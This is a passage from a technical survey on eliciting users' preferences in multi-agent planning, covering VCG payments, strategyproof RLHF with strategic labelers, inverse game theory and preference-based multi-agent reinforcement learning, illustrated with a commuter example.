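Here *c*<sub>j</sub>(*a*) is the disutility that user *j* reports for plan *a*, and *a*\* is the plan the planner chooses. If the commuters share, X gets the best possible plan and Y pays nothing. If Y takes the train, X's disutility rises from 10 to 14, so Y pays 4. The train is now 4 units dearer for Y than sharing:

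| | Sharing | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Y's true disutility | 10 | 9.5 |
| Y's payment | 0 | 4 |
| Total for Y | 10 | 13.5 |

Y no longer wants to lie. A commuter whose weight really was 1 would still choose the train, at 5 + 4 = 9, and that would be right because the two commuters' total disutility would be 19 instead of 20. In general, a user's disutility plus payment equals everyone's total disutility minus an amount that the user's answers can't change. The planner already minimises that total when the user is honest, so no lie can reduce it.

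This assumes that money can change hands and that one unit of disutility means the same for everyone, which doesn't fit the commuters well. A unit of money is worth 0.4 units of disutility to X and 0.82 to Y, so a cash charge of 4 would add only 3.28 units to Y's disutility. That is enough to stop this lie, but it is less than X's loss. The planner could instead convert everything into money and charge Y the 10 that X pays in extra fare. But then each minute of X's time would count as 1.5 units of money and each minute of Y's as 0.22, so the plan would favour the user who cares less about money, who may just be richer.

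VCG also requires users to state their utility functions, which some users can't do even if they are honest, as Rădulescu and colleagues point out. The planner must also find a plan that is at least close to the best. If a search might stop early at a poor plan, a user could gain by giving false answers that steer it to a better one. This is a concern for a planner that asks its questions halfway through a search.

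Rădulescu and colleagues describe a public tender for road maintenance, in which the companies know their own costs. Where the conditions hold, the right payments make it best for the companies to report those costs honestly, however the road authority weighs money against traffic delays. The authority can therefore compute a coverage set first and choose its weights after seeing the options.

Setting payments can require more questions than choosing a plan. Suppose the planner knows that X's weight is 0.4 and that Y's is somewhere below 0.96. This is enough to choose the shared taxi, but not to set X's payment. X owes something for sharing if Y would rather take the train, and the amount could be anything from 0 to 4. In *Regret-Based Incremental Partial Revelation Mechanisms*, Hyafil and Boutilier choose outcomes by minimax regret and argue that a planner can direct its questions at uncertainty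 about the plan and the payments at once.

### Honesty with partial answers

Asking for less than a full utility function weakens the guarantee. In *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2007) divide each user's possible utility functions into a limited number of groups, and each user reports only which group contains theirs.

In the commuter example, suppose the planner splits Y's possible weights at 0.94, treats every weight above that as 0.97, and sends everyone in the top group by train for a charge of 4. A user with a weight of 0.95 would then have a total of 10.25, compared with 10 for sharing, and so would gain 0.25 by claiming to be in the lower group. Moving the boundary to 0.96 would solve the problem, but only while X's weight is 0.4. The right boundary is 0.8 + 0.4*w*<sub>X</sub>, so no fixed set of groups has a boundary in the right place for every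 X.

A classic result by Roberts, which Hyafil and Boutilier apply to this setting, implies that honesty can't be every user's best policy regardless of what the others do. They show that the problem remains even if honesty only has to be best on average, given what each user believes about the others. They therefore accept a small incentive to lie. A program chooses the groups to reduce both the possible gain from lying and the loss in total utility, with a worst-case limit on each. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a gain of 0.25 may not be worth the trouble of working out which lie to tell, particularly for a user who doesn't know X's weight.

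### Questions that give away other people's answers

The planner could avoid fixed groups by asking X first and then placing Y's boundary exactly where it matters. But Y can learn about X from the question. If the planner asks whether Y would still take the train at a fare of 9.17, Y can work backwards to a boundary of 0.96 and a weight for X of 0.4. Without payments, this can give Y a reason to lie. Exact VCG payments would remove that reason, since honesty would be Y's best policy whatever X had said.

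Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Vote Elicitation*, give an example with three voters and three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Voters approve as many options as they like, the option with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties. Voter 1 approves either *a* or *c*, with equal probability. Voter 2 approves either *c* alone or both *b* and *c*, again with equal probability. Voter 3 values *a* at 1, *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0, and honestly approves only *a*. Adding *b* makes a difference only if voter 2 approves both *b* and *c*, and then voter 3's results are:

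| Voter 1 approves | Voter 3 approves only *a* | Voter 3 also approves *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* wins (1) | *a* and *b* tie (0.625) |
| *c* | *c* wins (0) | *b* and *c* tie (0.125) |

Voter 3 does better by answering honestly when it knows nothing about the others' votes, averaging 0.5 points instead of 0.375. But the quickest way to find the winner is to ask voter 1 first, then voter 3 if the answer was *a* or voter 2 if it was *c*. If voter 3 is asked last, it can infer from that alone that voter 1 approved *c* and that *b* still has a chance. Voter 3 then gains an eighth of a point by approving *b*, while voter 1, who wanted only *c*, loses half a point on average.

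When the planner asks for preferences piece by piece, its questions can reveal information. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a voter can tell how somebody else voted from whether the first question is about *a* or *b*. If voters learn nothing except that it is their turn, the order of the questions gives them no new reason to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm concede that this is hard to arrange, since even the time at which a question arrives is a clue.

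Their remedy is a rule they call nondivulging. The planner may choose a voter's next question based only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other people's answers may decide whether the voter gets another question, but not which one. The rule reduces the savings from asking in stages. The series of questions for the two commuters in the previous section would break it, because the planner chose what to ask X based on Y's answers.

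A questionnaire written in advance satisfies the rule automatically. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines such a questionnaire with VCG payments. Its main example is a grid operator that pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. Each household compares *K* pairs of schedules, which the planner selects beforehand to be as informative as possible overall. The planner estimates each household's costs from its answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, then uses the estimates to calculate the schedule and payments.

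They prove that, with high probability, no household can gain more than ε by lying, where

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{K}}$$

up to constants and logarithms, and *d* is the number of features that determine a household's costs. The payments give each household a stake in the planner's estimate of the total cost, so a lie can gain only as much as the planner would otherwise have misjudged that household's own costs. An honest household loses at most ε by taking part. Halving ε takes four times as many questions, and the proof requires more than *d*(*d* + 1)/2 of them, or 55 for ten features.

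Comparisons without money show how a household's costs relate to one another but not how large they are. The planner infers their size from how erratic the answers are, so it has to assume how erratic each household normally is, and that assumption is hard to check. If a household is more consistent than assumed, the planner will overestimate its costs.

### Negotiating without showing the answers

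An agent that negotiates for its user can keep the user's answers from the other side, so the user can safely be honest. The difficulty is deciding when a question is worth bothering the user. In the model from *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation During Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015), the agent can learn exactly what one possible agreement is worth to its user, but asking bothers the user.

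Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, allow other kinds of question. Their agent can make a limited number of offers. For each possible agreement it has an estimate of its user's utility and a probability α that the opponent will accept. If it plans to offer *x*<sub>1</sub>, then *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *x*<sub>D</sub>, its expected utility is

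$$\sum_{k=1}^{D} \alpha_k\, \mathbb{E}[u(x_k)] \prod_{j<k} (1-\alpha_j)$$

because it gets to offer *k* only if the opponent has refused everything before it. The agent uses this formula to work out each question's expected value of information, and asks the question for which that exceeds the cost by most. If no question is worth its cost, it asks nothing.

In their example, a home energy system negotiates with a neighbour on Alice's behalf. It can offer some battery capacity now or some energy in 15 minutes. Say the battery deal is worth 0.7 to Alice, while the energy deal could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The energy deal is better on average, so the agent would offer it first. It could ask Alice whether the energy deal is worth more than 0.75. If Alice says yes, nothing changes. If Alice says no, the energy deal's expected value falls to 0.625, and the agent offers the battery deal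 first instead. The value of asking is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.7 - 0.625)\;\alpha_{\text{battery}}\;\alpha_{\text{energy}}$$

With acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the value of asking is 0.015, so the agent should ask only if the burden on Alice is smaller than that. The value depends on both probabilities because the order of the offers matters only if the neighbour would have accepted either. An agreement that the opponent will almost certainly refuse is hardly worth asking about. The agent can therefore use its estimate of the opponent's preferences to spare Alice some questions, even though neither side reveals its preferences directly.

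Baarslag and Kaisers prove that their program finds the best single question and that, for a fixed number of questions, its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible agreements. The program doesn't consider how useful a question would be in combination with later ones. They tested it on three scenarios from a 2012 negotiation competition, with ten offers per negotiation. It did better than a program that chose the questions that most reduced its uncertainty about the user, no matter how much utility was lost by asking. It also did significantly better than asking nothing, as long as each question reduced utility by less than 6% of the highest possible value. Above that, asking was seldom worthwhile.

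The opponent in these tests made no offers of its own and only accepted or refused the agent's. The agent's best strategy is to make its chosen offers in order of expected utility, so a more attentive opponent could learn roughly what the agent's user likes best from the first few offers, even if the answers stay secret. The possible agreements were also fixed from the start, so the agents weren't working out a joint plan as they negotiated.

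In *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024) look for the best whole sequence of questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's preferences. This goal is closer to that of the rival that did worse in the 2017 tests.

### Lying to a system that learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models have people called labelers compare pairs of outputs on a large scale, then train the model to produce the kind the labelers prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labelers who care how the model behaves have a reason to exaggerate once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

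Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what a developer can do about misreporting without payments. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the other labelers do. One example has two labelers and two options with value vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first number and labeler 2 only about the second. If both are honest, the first option wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second number as much as they like the first, the first option's total falls to 0.5 and the second option wins. Labeler 1 then gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5.

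A planner built to assume that more is never worse would reject that lie. But claiming to care three times as strongly about the first number, the same kind of exaggeration as Y's, would work just as well. In the worst case, a single labeler can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

Preventing such lies entirely can greatly reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible total utility, however much data it has. They treat the problem as a vote and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options. That voter might want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options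 might be worthless. These are worst cases, and the loss in an ordinary problem could be much smaller.

To do better, they restrict the problem and take medians instead of averages. Suppose three labelers report weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.82 on some feature. If the last one claims 1 instead, the average rises from 0.54 to 0.6, but the median stays at 0.5. Their method estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median for each feature separately, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates that fit the data. With *n* comparisons per labeler and *d* features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). The loss compared with the best policy is at most about

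$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants and how well the data cover the possible policies. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to answer a hundred times as many questions to keep the second term the same.

The developer must be able to set the average level of every feature independently, within limits, which is a serious restriction when planning with conflicting objectives. The commuters' planner can't do that, because no option is both as cheap as the train and as fast as the taxi. If one existed, both commuters would choose it and Y would have no reason to lie. The method therefore suits disagreements about direction, such as whether a model's answers should be longer or shorter, much better than it suits trade-offs.

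*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is more hopeful about labelers whose answers contain no randomness. They can misstate which option they prefer but not how strongly, and ordinary RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that amounts to a separate vote on each issue. When answers are noisy, how often a labeler picks an option also indicates how much they like it, so they can exaggerate the strength of their preference. The effect is small if labelers have clear preferences on every question that matters. Comparisons of the real options protected the commuters' planner from Y's lie for the same reason.

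### Teams with nothing to gain from lying

Many teams don't need protection against lying. Rădulescu and colleagues give the examples of a soccer team and of agents that belong to one company. If all the users have the same utility function and the planner maximises it, no user can get a plan they like better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues find that when all labelers want the same thing, the first term of their bound disappears, but the factor of *k* in the second remains.

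Users don't have to agree completely to be honest, either. Y's lie raises Y's result by 0.5 and lowers X's by 4, so Y would be honest if Y cared about X's result more than one eighth as much as about their own. Colleagues who plan together every week may well care that much, or worry about getting caught.

People who share interests can still be careless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive labelers alongside strategic ones and describes payment schemes that can encourage honest opinions even when nobody can check them against the truth. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers platforms, such as navigation apps, that must identify their most accurate contributors when some may be misreporting on purpose.

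Researchers can also easily treat a group as a team when it isn't one. Tabakhi and colleagues, for example, treated separate smart homes as a team, so a household could push the inconvenient hours onto its neighbours by exaggerating how much it minds running the dryer at night. Landolt and colleagues start from almost the same situation but assume that households will exaggerate if it gets them a better deal.

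## Learning utility functions from how agents respond to advice (2026)

A planner that can't rely on what users say can infer their preferences from how their agents behave. Rădulescu and colleagues suggested this in their 2019 survey, and researchers had already studied it under the name inverse game theory. Most of that work starts from a record of past behaviour and assumes that it is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could have done better for its user by acting differently.

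Such a record can reveal very little. Suppose both commuters take the train every day. That is an equilibrium whenever both weights on cost are at least 4/7, so the record doesn't distinguish a commuter with a weight of 0.6, who would much rather share a taxi, from one with a weight of 0.9, who wouldn't. If utility can take any form, the record reveals even less, because any behaviour is an equilibrium for users who value every outcome at zero. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) excludes that case by making each user's numbers add up to 1. A computer can then quickly find utilities that fit the record if it is given the structure of the game, such as which agents affect one another. If it has to infer the structure too, the problem is NP-hard.

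Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, had already relaxed the assumption of perfect play. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, like the commuters' cost and time, and predict behaviour that would leave the agents with no more regret than their observed behaviour does, whatever the weights. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, report that one established family of methods is highly sensitive to noise in the records. They instead look for the utilities under which the agents could have gained the least, in total, by acting differently.

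### Advice as a question

Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, let the planner intervene. Their moderator knows which agents there are and what each can do, but nothing about their utilities. The agents play the same game again and again, and each round goes like this:

1. The moderator announces a scheme, which gives a probability for every joint action.
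2. It draws one joint action from the scheme and privately tells each agent its part.
3. Each agent infers from the scheme what the moderator has probably told the others, and chooses an action.
4. The moderator sees what everybody did.

The moderator can't pay the agents or force them to obey. It can only choose advice whose acceptance or refusal will be informative.

Take a commuter X with a weight of 0.7, who, as before, does better with a taxi if the chance that Y will share it is above about 64%. To find that threshold, the moderator always advises X to take the train, and advises Y to take a taxi with probability *p*. A taxi gains X 2.5 if Y obeys advice to share and loses X 4.5 if Y takes the train, so X's average gain from ignoring the advice is 7*p* − 4.5. The moderator repeatedly halves the range:

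| Probability of advising Y to take a taxi | X's gain from taking a taxi | Does X ever take one? | Range left for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | no | 50% to 100% |
| 75% | 0.75 | yes | 50% to 75% |
| 62.5% | −0.125 | no | 62.5% to 75% |
| 68.75% | 0.3125 | yes | 62.5% to 68.75% |

The threshold gives the ratio between X's possible loss and possible gain, which is 1.8. If the moderator also knows the fares, the journey times and that utility is linear, the moderator can use these four schemes to place X's weight between 0.696 and 0.711. Each further scheme halves the threshold's range.

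Alanqary and colleagues apply the same search to each pair of actions. With *n* agents, at most *m* actions each and *M* joint actions, learning the utilities to within ε takes a number of schemes proportional to

$$n\,m\,M \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

### Best responses and noisy ones

The best-response model assumes that an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while quantal response assumes only that better actions are more likely. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses the classic version of quantal response, in which every action has some chance of being chosen. For two actions, it is the Bradley–Terry formula. At *p* = 50%, X would lose 1 in expected utility by taking a taxi, but would still take one 27% of the time if the noise level were 1. At the same noise level, a commuter who stood to lose only 0.5 would take one 38%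 of the time. A moderator that knows the noise level can therefore infer the size of a utility difference from how often an agent chooses each action. Wu and colleagues study a leader who learns about a single follower this way, and prove that learning from noisy responses can require far fewer observations than learning from best responses.

In Alanqary and colleagues' version, agents never switch to an action worse than the advised one. Each remaining action's probability is proportional to *e*<sup>β × gain</sup>, where β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. The moderator doesn't know β, so it can't infer the size of a gain from how often the agent chooses an action. If X takes a taxi 68% of the time at *p* = 75%, the gain could be 0.75 with β = 1, or 7.5 with β = 0.1. The moderator therefore records only which actions sometimes replace the advised one.

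For a commuter with two options, noise therefore adds nothing. X takes a taxi always or never under best response, and sometimes or never under quantal response, and the threshold is the same. Noise helps only when an agent has at least three actions. Suppose a delivery van can take the coast road, the motorway or the hill road, and a second van will be on either the coast road or the hill road. The moderator wants to know which of two versions of the hill road's utility is true:

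| First van's route | Second van on the coast road | Second van on the hill road |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 0 | 8 |
| Motorway | 5 | 5 |
| Hill road, version 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Hill road, version 2 | 11 | −5 |

In both versions, the coast road is best when the probability that the second van is there is below 3/8, the hill road when it is above 5/8, and the motorway in between. So an agent that always takes its best action will behave the same way in both versions, whatever the moderator advises.

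Now suppose the agent is noisy. The moderator advises it to take the coast road, under a scheme that puts the second van there 52% of the time. The coast road is then worth 3.84 and the motorway 5. The hill road is worth 4.16 in version 1 and 3.32 in version 2, so the agent sometimes takes it in version 1 but never in version 2. A perfect agent would always take the motorway, so the moderator would never learn how the other two roads compare.

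Alanqary and colleagues prove that quantal responses identify utilities up to a positive affine transformation. The proof excludes games with certain exact coincidences in the utilities, and games in which one of an agent's actions is never worse than another, whatever the other agents do, and is sometimes better.

### What the responses leave open

Different utilities can produce the same best responses, which can be shown geometrically. Each road is plotted as a point, with its utility when the second van is on the coast road on the horizontal axis and its utility when the van isn't there on the vertical axis. The points are (0, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 0). The agent's switch from the motorway to the hill road at a probability of 5/8 fixes the slope of the line between those two roads' points, but not the distance between them. The hill road's point can therefore move along that line from (8,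 0) to (11, −5) without changing any best response.

With more agents, there is one axis for each combination of the others' actions, and an agent's actions are the corners of a solid shape. Alanqary and colleagues prove that two games produce the same best responses exactly when the relevant faces of these shapes have the same angles and meet in the same pattern, though the faces may move in or out. Noisy responses also fix the slope of the line that cuts across the shape from the coast road to the hill road, leaving only the shape's size and position unknown.

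Its size is unknown because multiplying all of a user's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. Its position is unknown because the agent's choices are also unaffected by any amount that depends only on what the others do. This second gap is serious for a planner. Suppose X's utility were 10 higher whenever Y takes the train:

| | Y takes a taxi | Y takes the train, original | Y takes the train, changed |
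|---|---|---|---|
| X takes a taxi | −10 | −17 | −7 |
| X takes the train | −12.5 | −12.5 | −2.5 |

X would respond to all advice as before, because both of X's options improve equally when Y takes the train. But the original X prefers sharing a taxi to both taking the train, and the changed X prefers the reverse. If Y's weight is also 0.7, both outcomes are equilibria, and the moderator can't learn which one X prefers by giving advice. It could find out with one comparison query. It could also work out the answer if it knew the fares and times and that utility is linear, but Alanqary and colleagues don't assume it knows these things.

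### Advice that agents will follow

A moderator that only wants agents to follow its advice doesn't have to learn everything first. Alanqary and colleagues measure the moderator's performance by regret, which here means the total utility that agents gain by deviating from its advice. If everybody obeys, the regret for that round is zero. If X takes a taxi at *p* = 75%, it is 0.75. The measure multiplies each gain by the probability of the advice that prompted it, so bad advice counts for little if the moderator rarely gives it.

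Their online algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep the set of all utility functions that fit the responses so far.
2. Take a point near the centre of this set as a guess.
3. Compute a correlated equilibrium for the guess, meaning a scheme whose advice no agent would gain by ignoring, and draw advice from it.
4. Keep the same scheme as long as everybody obeys. If anybody doesn't, discard all the utility functions under which the agents would have lost, in total, by switching. Then go back to step 2.

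If the moderator advises both commuters to take a taxi and only X refuses, for example, it learns what it would have learned from X answering "train" to a comparison query. The total regret over *T* rounds is at most proportional to

$$n\,M \log T$$

under either response model. A switch can bring the agents a large gain only if the set still contains very different utility functions. Each such switch removes a fixed share of a slightly enlarged version of the set, so there can't be many of them. The technique builds on *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021).

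Average regret per round therefore falls towards zero, but this may take a very long time. The algorithm searches over four unknown numbers when there are two commuters and more than ten million when there are twenty, because it treats every combination of the other commuters' actions separately. Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid this growth in games where, for instance, each agent's utility depends on only a few neighbours.

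Low regret also doesn't mean that users like the result. If both commuters have a weight of 0.7 and the moderator's first guess leads it to advise the train, both will obey. The regret is zero and the moderator never tries anything else, although both commuters would rather share a taxi.

### Agents that don't fit the model

Alanqary and colleagues ran no experiments, and their results apply to real agents only if those agents respond as the model assumes. Their logarithmic count is of schemes, and each scheme may take many rounds. In version 1 of the van example, an agent with β = 1 takes the hill road 25% of the time, and the moderator has a 95% chance of seeing this within 11 rounds. With β = 10, the agent takes it about once in 4,400 rounds, and the moderator needs over 13,000 rounds for the same chance. The moderator therefore needs at least an upper limit on β to know how long to wait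 before concluding that an agent never takes a road.

Agents that sometimes make a choice worse than the advice cause a different problem. Under the classic model, X takes a taxi 27% of the time at *p* = 50%, and the moderator would wrongly conclude that the threshold is below 50%. The moderator is again using hard pruning, and the online algorithm has the same weakness.

The agents must also believe that the others will obey. If Y has a weight of 0.9, Y takes the train whatever the moderator says. Once X notices this, it will ignore the announced probabilities and stay on the train, and the moderator will learn nothing more about X's threshold.

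*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by paying the other agents enough that they nearly always follow the moderator's advice. It also allows for agents that are still learning which actions are best, and so may respond late to a change. The moderator lowers its payments to the agent it is studying for actions that agent chooses often, and raises them for the rest. On average, the payments settle where the agent has no reason to prefer any action. If one action then earns 0.3 less in payments than another, it must be worth about 0.3 more to the user. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and the moderator has to pay throughout.

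*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this approach to games with several stages, where the moderator sees only what happened, not the probabilities behind it. The algorithm alternates between learning agents' utilities, computing an equilibrium that suits the moderator's own goal, and steering agents towards it. The average payment eventually falls towards zero, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the average payment shrinks in proportion to the inverse eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

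All these methods assume that agents don't act against their immediate interests to influence later advice or payments. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower can always work out which false utilities to imitate to get nearly the greatest possible benefit. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, offer a partial defence for a related problem, in which a platform learns one user's beliefs from how the user responds to its signals. The platform waits a fixed number of rounds before using a response, so a misleading action hurts the user immediately and benefits them only later. For a user who values each round 10% less than the one before, a benefit 44 rounds away is worth only about 1% as much as an immediate one. Li and Lin prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that falls to zero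 against a user who values all rounds equally.

The game must also stay the same. Kuleshov and Schrijvers let it vary from day to day, as when some roads are closed, because they assume that the computer has information on how each change affects the outcomes. Alanqary and colleagues' moderator lacks this information, and it never restores a utility function it has discarded. If the train fare rises, a moderator that has learned only that X's possible loss is 1.8 times X's possible gain has to start again, whereas one that has learned X's weight on cost can predict what X will do.

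## Asking several users while a multi-agent system trains (2023 to 2026)

Agents that learn by trial and error could ask users about their preferences during learning. Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MOMALAND* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored this for groups of agents, where each agent must learn what its own user wants while learning to act alongside the others. They expected this to be much harder when each agent has its own utility function, because agents may then hide their own users' preferences and try to infer those of other agents' users.

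MOMAland is a collection of more than ten test environments, with accompanying algorithms, for agents with several objectives. When a team's utility function is unknown, the software trains a whole team for one set of weights, then starts again with the next set, instead of asking the user what they prefer. In one task, robots carrying a package together have to trade speed against keeping it steady. In the best run, 20 sets of weights produced only four teams that no other team beat on both objectives. The other 16 rounds of training produced no team worth choosing, and asking the user a few questions during training might have avoided some of them.

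For agents with separate utility functions, the experimenters set the weights themselves. In one test, 4,200 simulated drivers chose between three routes based on travel time and tolls. When all of them cared only about time, they crowded onto one route and the average trip took 18 units of time. When they all put at least half their weight on tolls, they split between the other two routes and the average fell to 15. With real drivers, someone would have to find out what the weights are.

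### Unknown weights and unknown objectives

In most of the methods so far, the planner can measure how well each plan does on every objective but doesn't have information about how much the user cares about each one. In other cases, the planner can't measure the objectives at all, because nobody has a formula for qualities such as a comfortable ride or a natural way of walking. The user can still say which of two results is better overall, and the computer has to infer what makes it better.

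Answers of this kind can reveal a user's combined utility without revealing its parts, so what a computer learns from one user may not apply to another. A user who weights both objectives equally gets utilities of 5, 6 and 5 from the earlier plans A = (10, 0), B = (6, 6) and C = (0, 10). A computer given only this user's preferences between plans could equally well infer the values (5, 5), (6, 6) and (5, 5). It would correctly choose B for this user, but it would also recommend B to a second user who puts a weight of 0.8 on the first objective and gets 8 from A and only 6 from B.

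Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the user answer that two results can't be compared, as well as that either one is better or that they are equally good. The user above would probably say that A and C, which are far apart on both objectives, can't be compared, but would call two plans at (5, 5) equally good.

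Their model extends the Bradley–Terry formula. Let δ<sub>i</sub> be the difference between the two results on objective *i*, in units of utility, and let δ̄ be the average of these differences. Each answer has a score *h*, and its probability is proportional to *e*<sup>h</sup>:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{can't compare}} = \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$$

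The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the user gives the last two answers. The differences themselves enter the formula only through their sum and their spread, which limits what any number of answers can reveal. With two objectives, enough varied comparisons determine both, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. (A user who is sensitive to small conflicts gives the same answers as one who is less sensitive to larger conflicts.)

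With three objectives, the ambiguity is much worse. Differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a sum of 3 and a spread of √6, so they lead to the same answers with the same probabilities, even though the second makes one objective worse and the first doesn't. Infinitely many other differences have the same sum and spread.

Drago and colleagues prove that the sum is always identifiable, so a planner can safely optimise the combined utility. Using the learned objectives with other weights is riskier. With two objectives, every policy found this way is on the true Pareto front, though the planner may miss part of the front. With three, the policies may fall slightly short of the front, and the gap can grow as the weights become less equal. With more than three, there is no useful guarantee.

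The fourth answer also makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues show that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements gives a convex fitting problem, so a standard program may return a solution that isn't the best one. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "can't compare" answers, the answers that show where the objectives conflict.

All this concerns a single expert. If several users care about the same objectives in different proportions, it seems better to ask first about each objective separately ("which ride was smoother?") and then about how much each user values it, because the answers about the objectives would apply to all users.

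### A teacher for each agent

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, do collect separate answers for each agent during training. Earlier methods asked one person to compare the behaviour of the whole team, which is hard when its members do different jobs. Here each agent has its own teacher, who looks at two short recordings and says in which one that agent did better. The method works like this:

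1. The agents act, and the computer stores what happened.
2. Every 500 rounds, it draws 300 random pairs of recordings for each agent and shows them to that agent's teacher.
3. It uses the answers to update a reward model for each agent, which predicts how highly the teacher would rate any behaviour.
4. It adds up the models' predictions and trains the team on the total, using a standard algorithm called QMIX. It also recalculates the rewards for everything it has stored.

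If σ<sup>+</sup> is the recording that the teacher of agent *i* preferred and σ<sup>−</sup> is the other one, the computer fits the model by minimising

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{R_i(\sigma^+)}}{e^{R_i(\sigma^+)}+e^{R_i(\sigma^-)}} \;+\; \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; R(\sigma^-)-R(\sigma^+)\bigr)\right]$$

*R*<sub>i</sub> is the model's total for agent *i* over a recording, and *R* is the sum over all agents. The first term is the Bradley–Terry formula. The second, weighted by λ = 0.02, penalizes cases where the teacher preferred a recording that the models rate as worse for the team.

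Mu and colleagues prove that training on the sum leads to a Nash equilibrium, but they assume that a teacher prefers a change in an agent's behaviour exactly when it makes the team better off, and that one agent's gain always outweighs the others' losses. Commuter Y's preference for the train violates both assumptions, because it makes Y 0.5 better off and leaves X 4 worse off. The teachers are therefore specialists judging one team, and the method doesn't cover users who want different things.

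The proofs rely heavily on this assumption. In the simplest version of the method, the computer tries changes to one agent at a time and keeps each change that the agent's teacher likes. This resembles Igarashi and Roijers's search for stable coalitions, which could cycle when users disagreed. This method can't cycle, because every accepted change raises the same total. Mu and colleagues treat this version as a thought experiment, since it needs unlimited recordings and a question about every possible change.

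If the commuters really disagree, the penalty could distort the computer's estimates of what they want. Y prefers the train, but the sum of the two commuters' utilities favours sharing by 3.5. The computer could reduce the penalty by raising its estimate of how much Y wants the train, which would have the same effect as Y exaggerating that preference.

Adding the models up is also risky because comparisons don't determine each model's scale. The proof for limited data assumes that all the models end up on the same scale. If Y's model came out ten times too large, Y's preference for the train would count as 5 against X's 4, and the computer would choose the train.

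The experiments used three small standard tasks, such as having three agents cover three landmarks without colliding, and a simulated phone factory. In the factory, three agents control the speeds of component mounting, assembly and testing. Working faster finishes more phones but uses more energy and can overfill the next stage's buffer. Teams trained on the teachers' answers did about as well as teams trained on the true reward, though on the landmark task they learned a little more slowly and performed slightly worse at the end. The results were still close with up to six agents.

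The teachers were hand-written rules that scored each recording. Such rules are already reward functions, so the tests show that the computer can recover and combine several reward functions, but not that the method works when nobody can write one. The method also outperformed two others that learn from comparisons of the whole team. However, whenever the individual teachers disagreed, the experimenters gave those two methods a random answer to imitate an overloaded human judge, which may explain some of the advantage.

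### Teachers who disagree

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows real conflict between users but has only one learning agent. In one test, one teacher wants a simulated two-legged runner to go fast, and another wants it to use a slow gait that saves energy. Their answers would largely cancel out if they were used to train a single model, so LEMUR learns a separate reward model for each teacher. It then trains six policies from the same stored experience, each with a different balance between the teachers. At the end, each person picks the policy that suits them best, so the system doesn't need a rule for whose wishes count more.

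In the main version, the objectives are unknown, but the computer has a rough estimate of how each teacher weighs them. The questions use slightly varied weights, so a teacher may have to judge a gait on behalf of someone who cares a bit more about energy, for example. A scripted teacher can do that easily, but a person would probably find it very strange. Adikari and colleagues also tried a version without known weights, and it still found good compromises.

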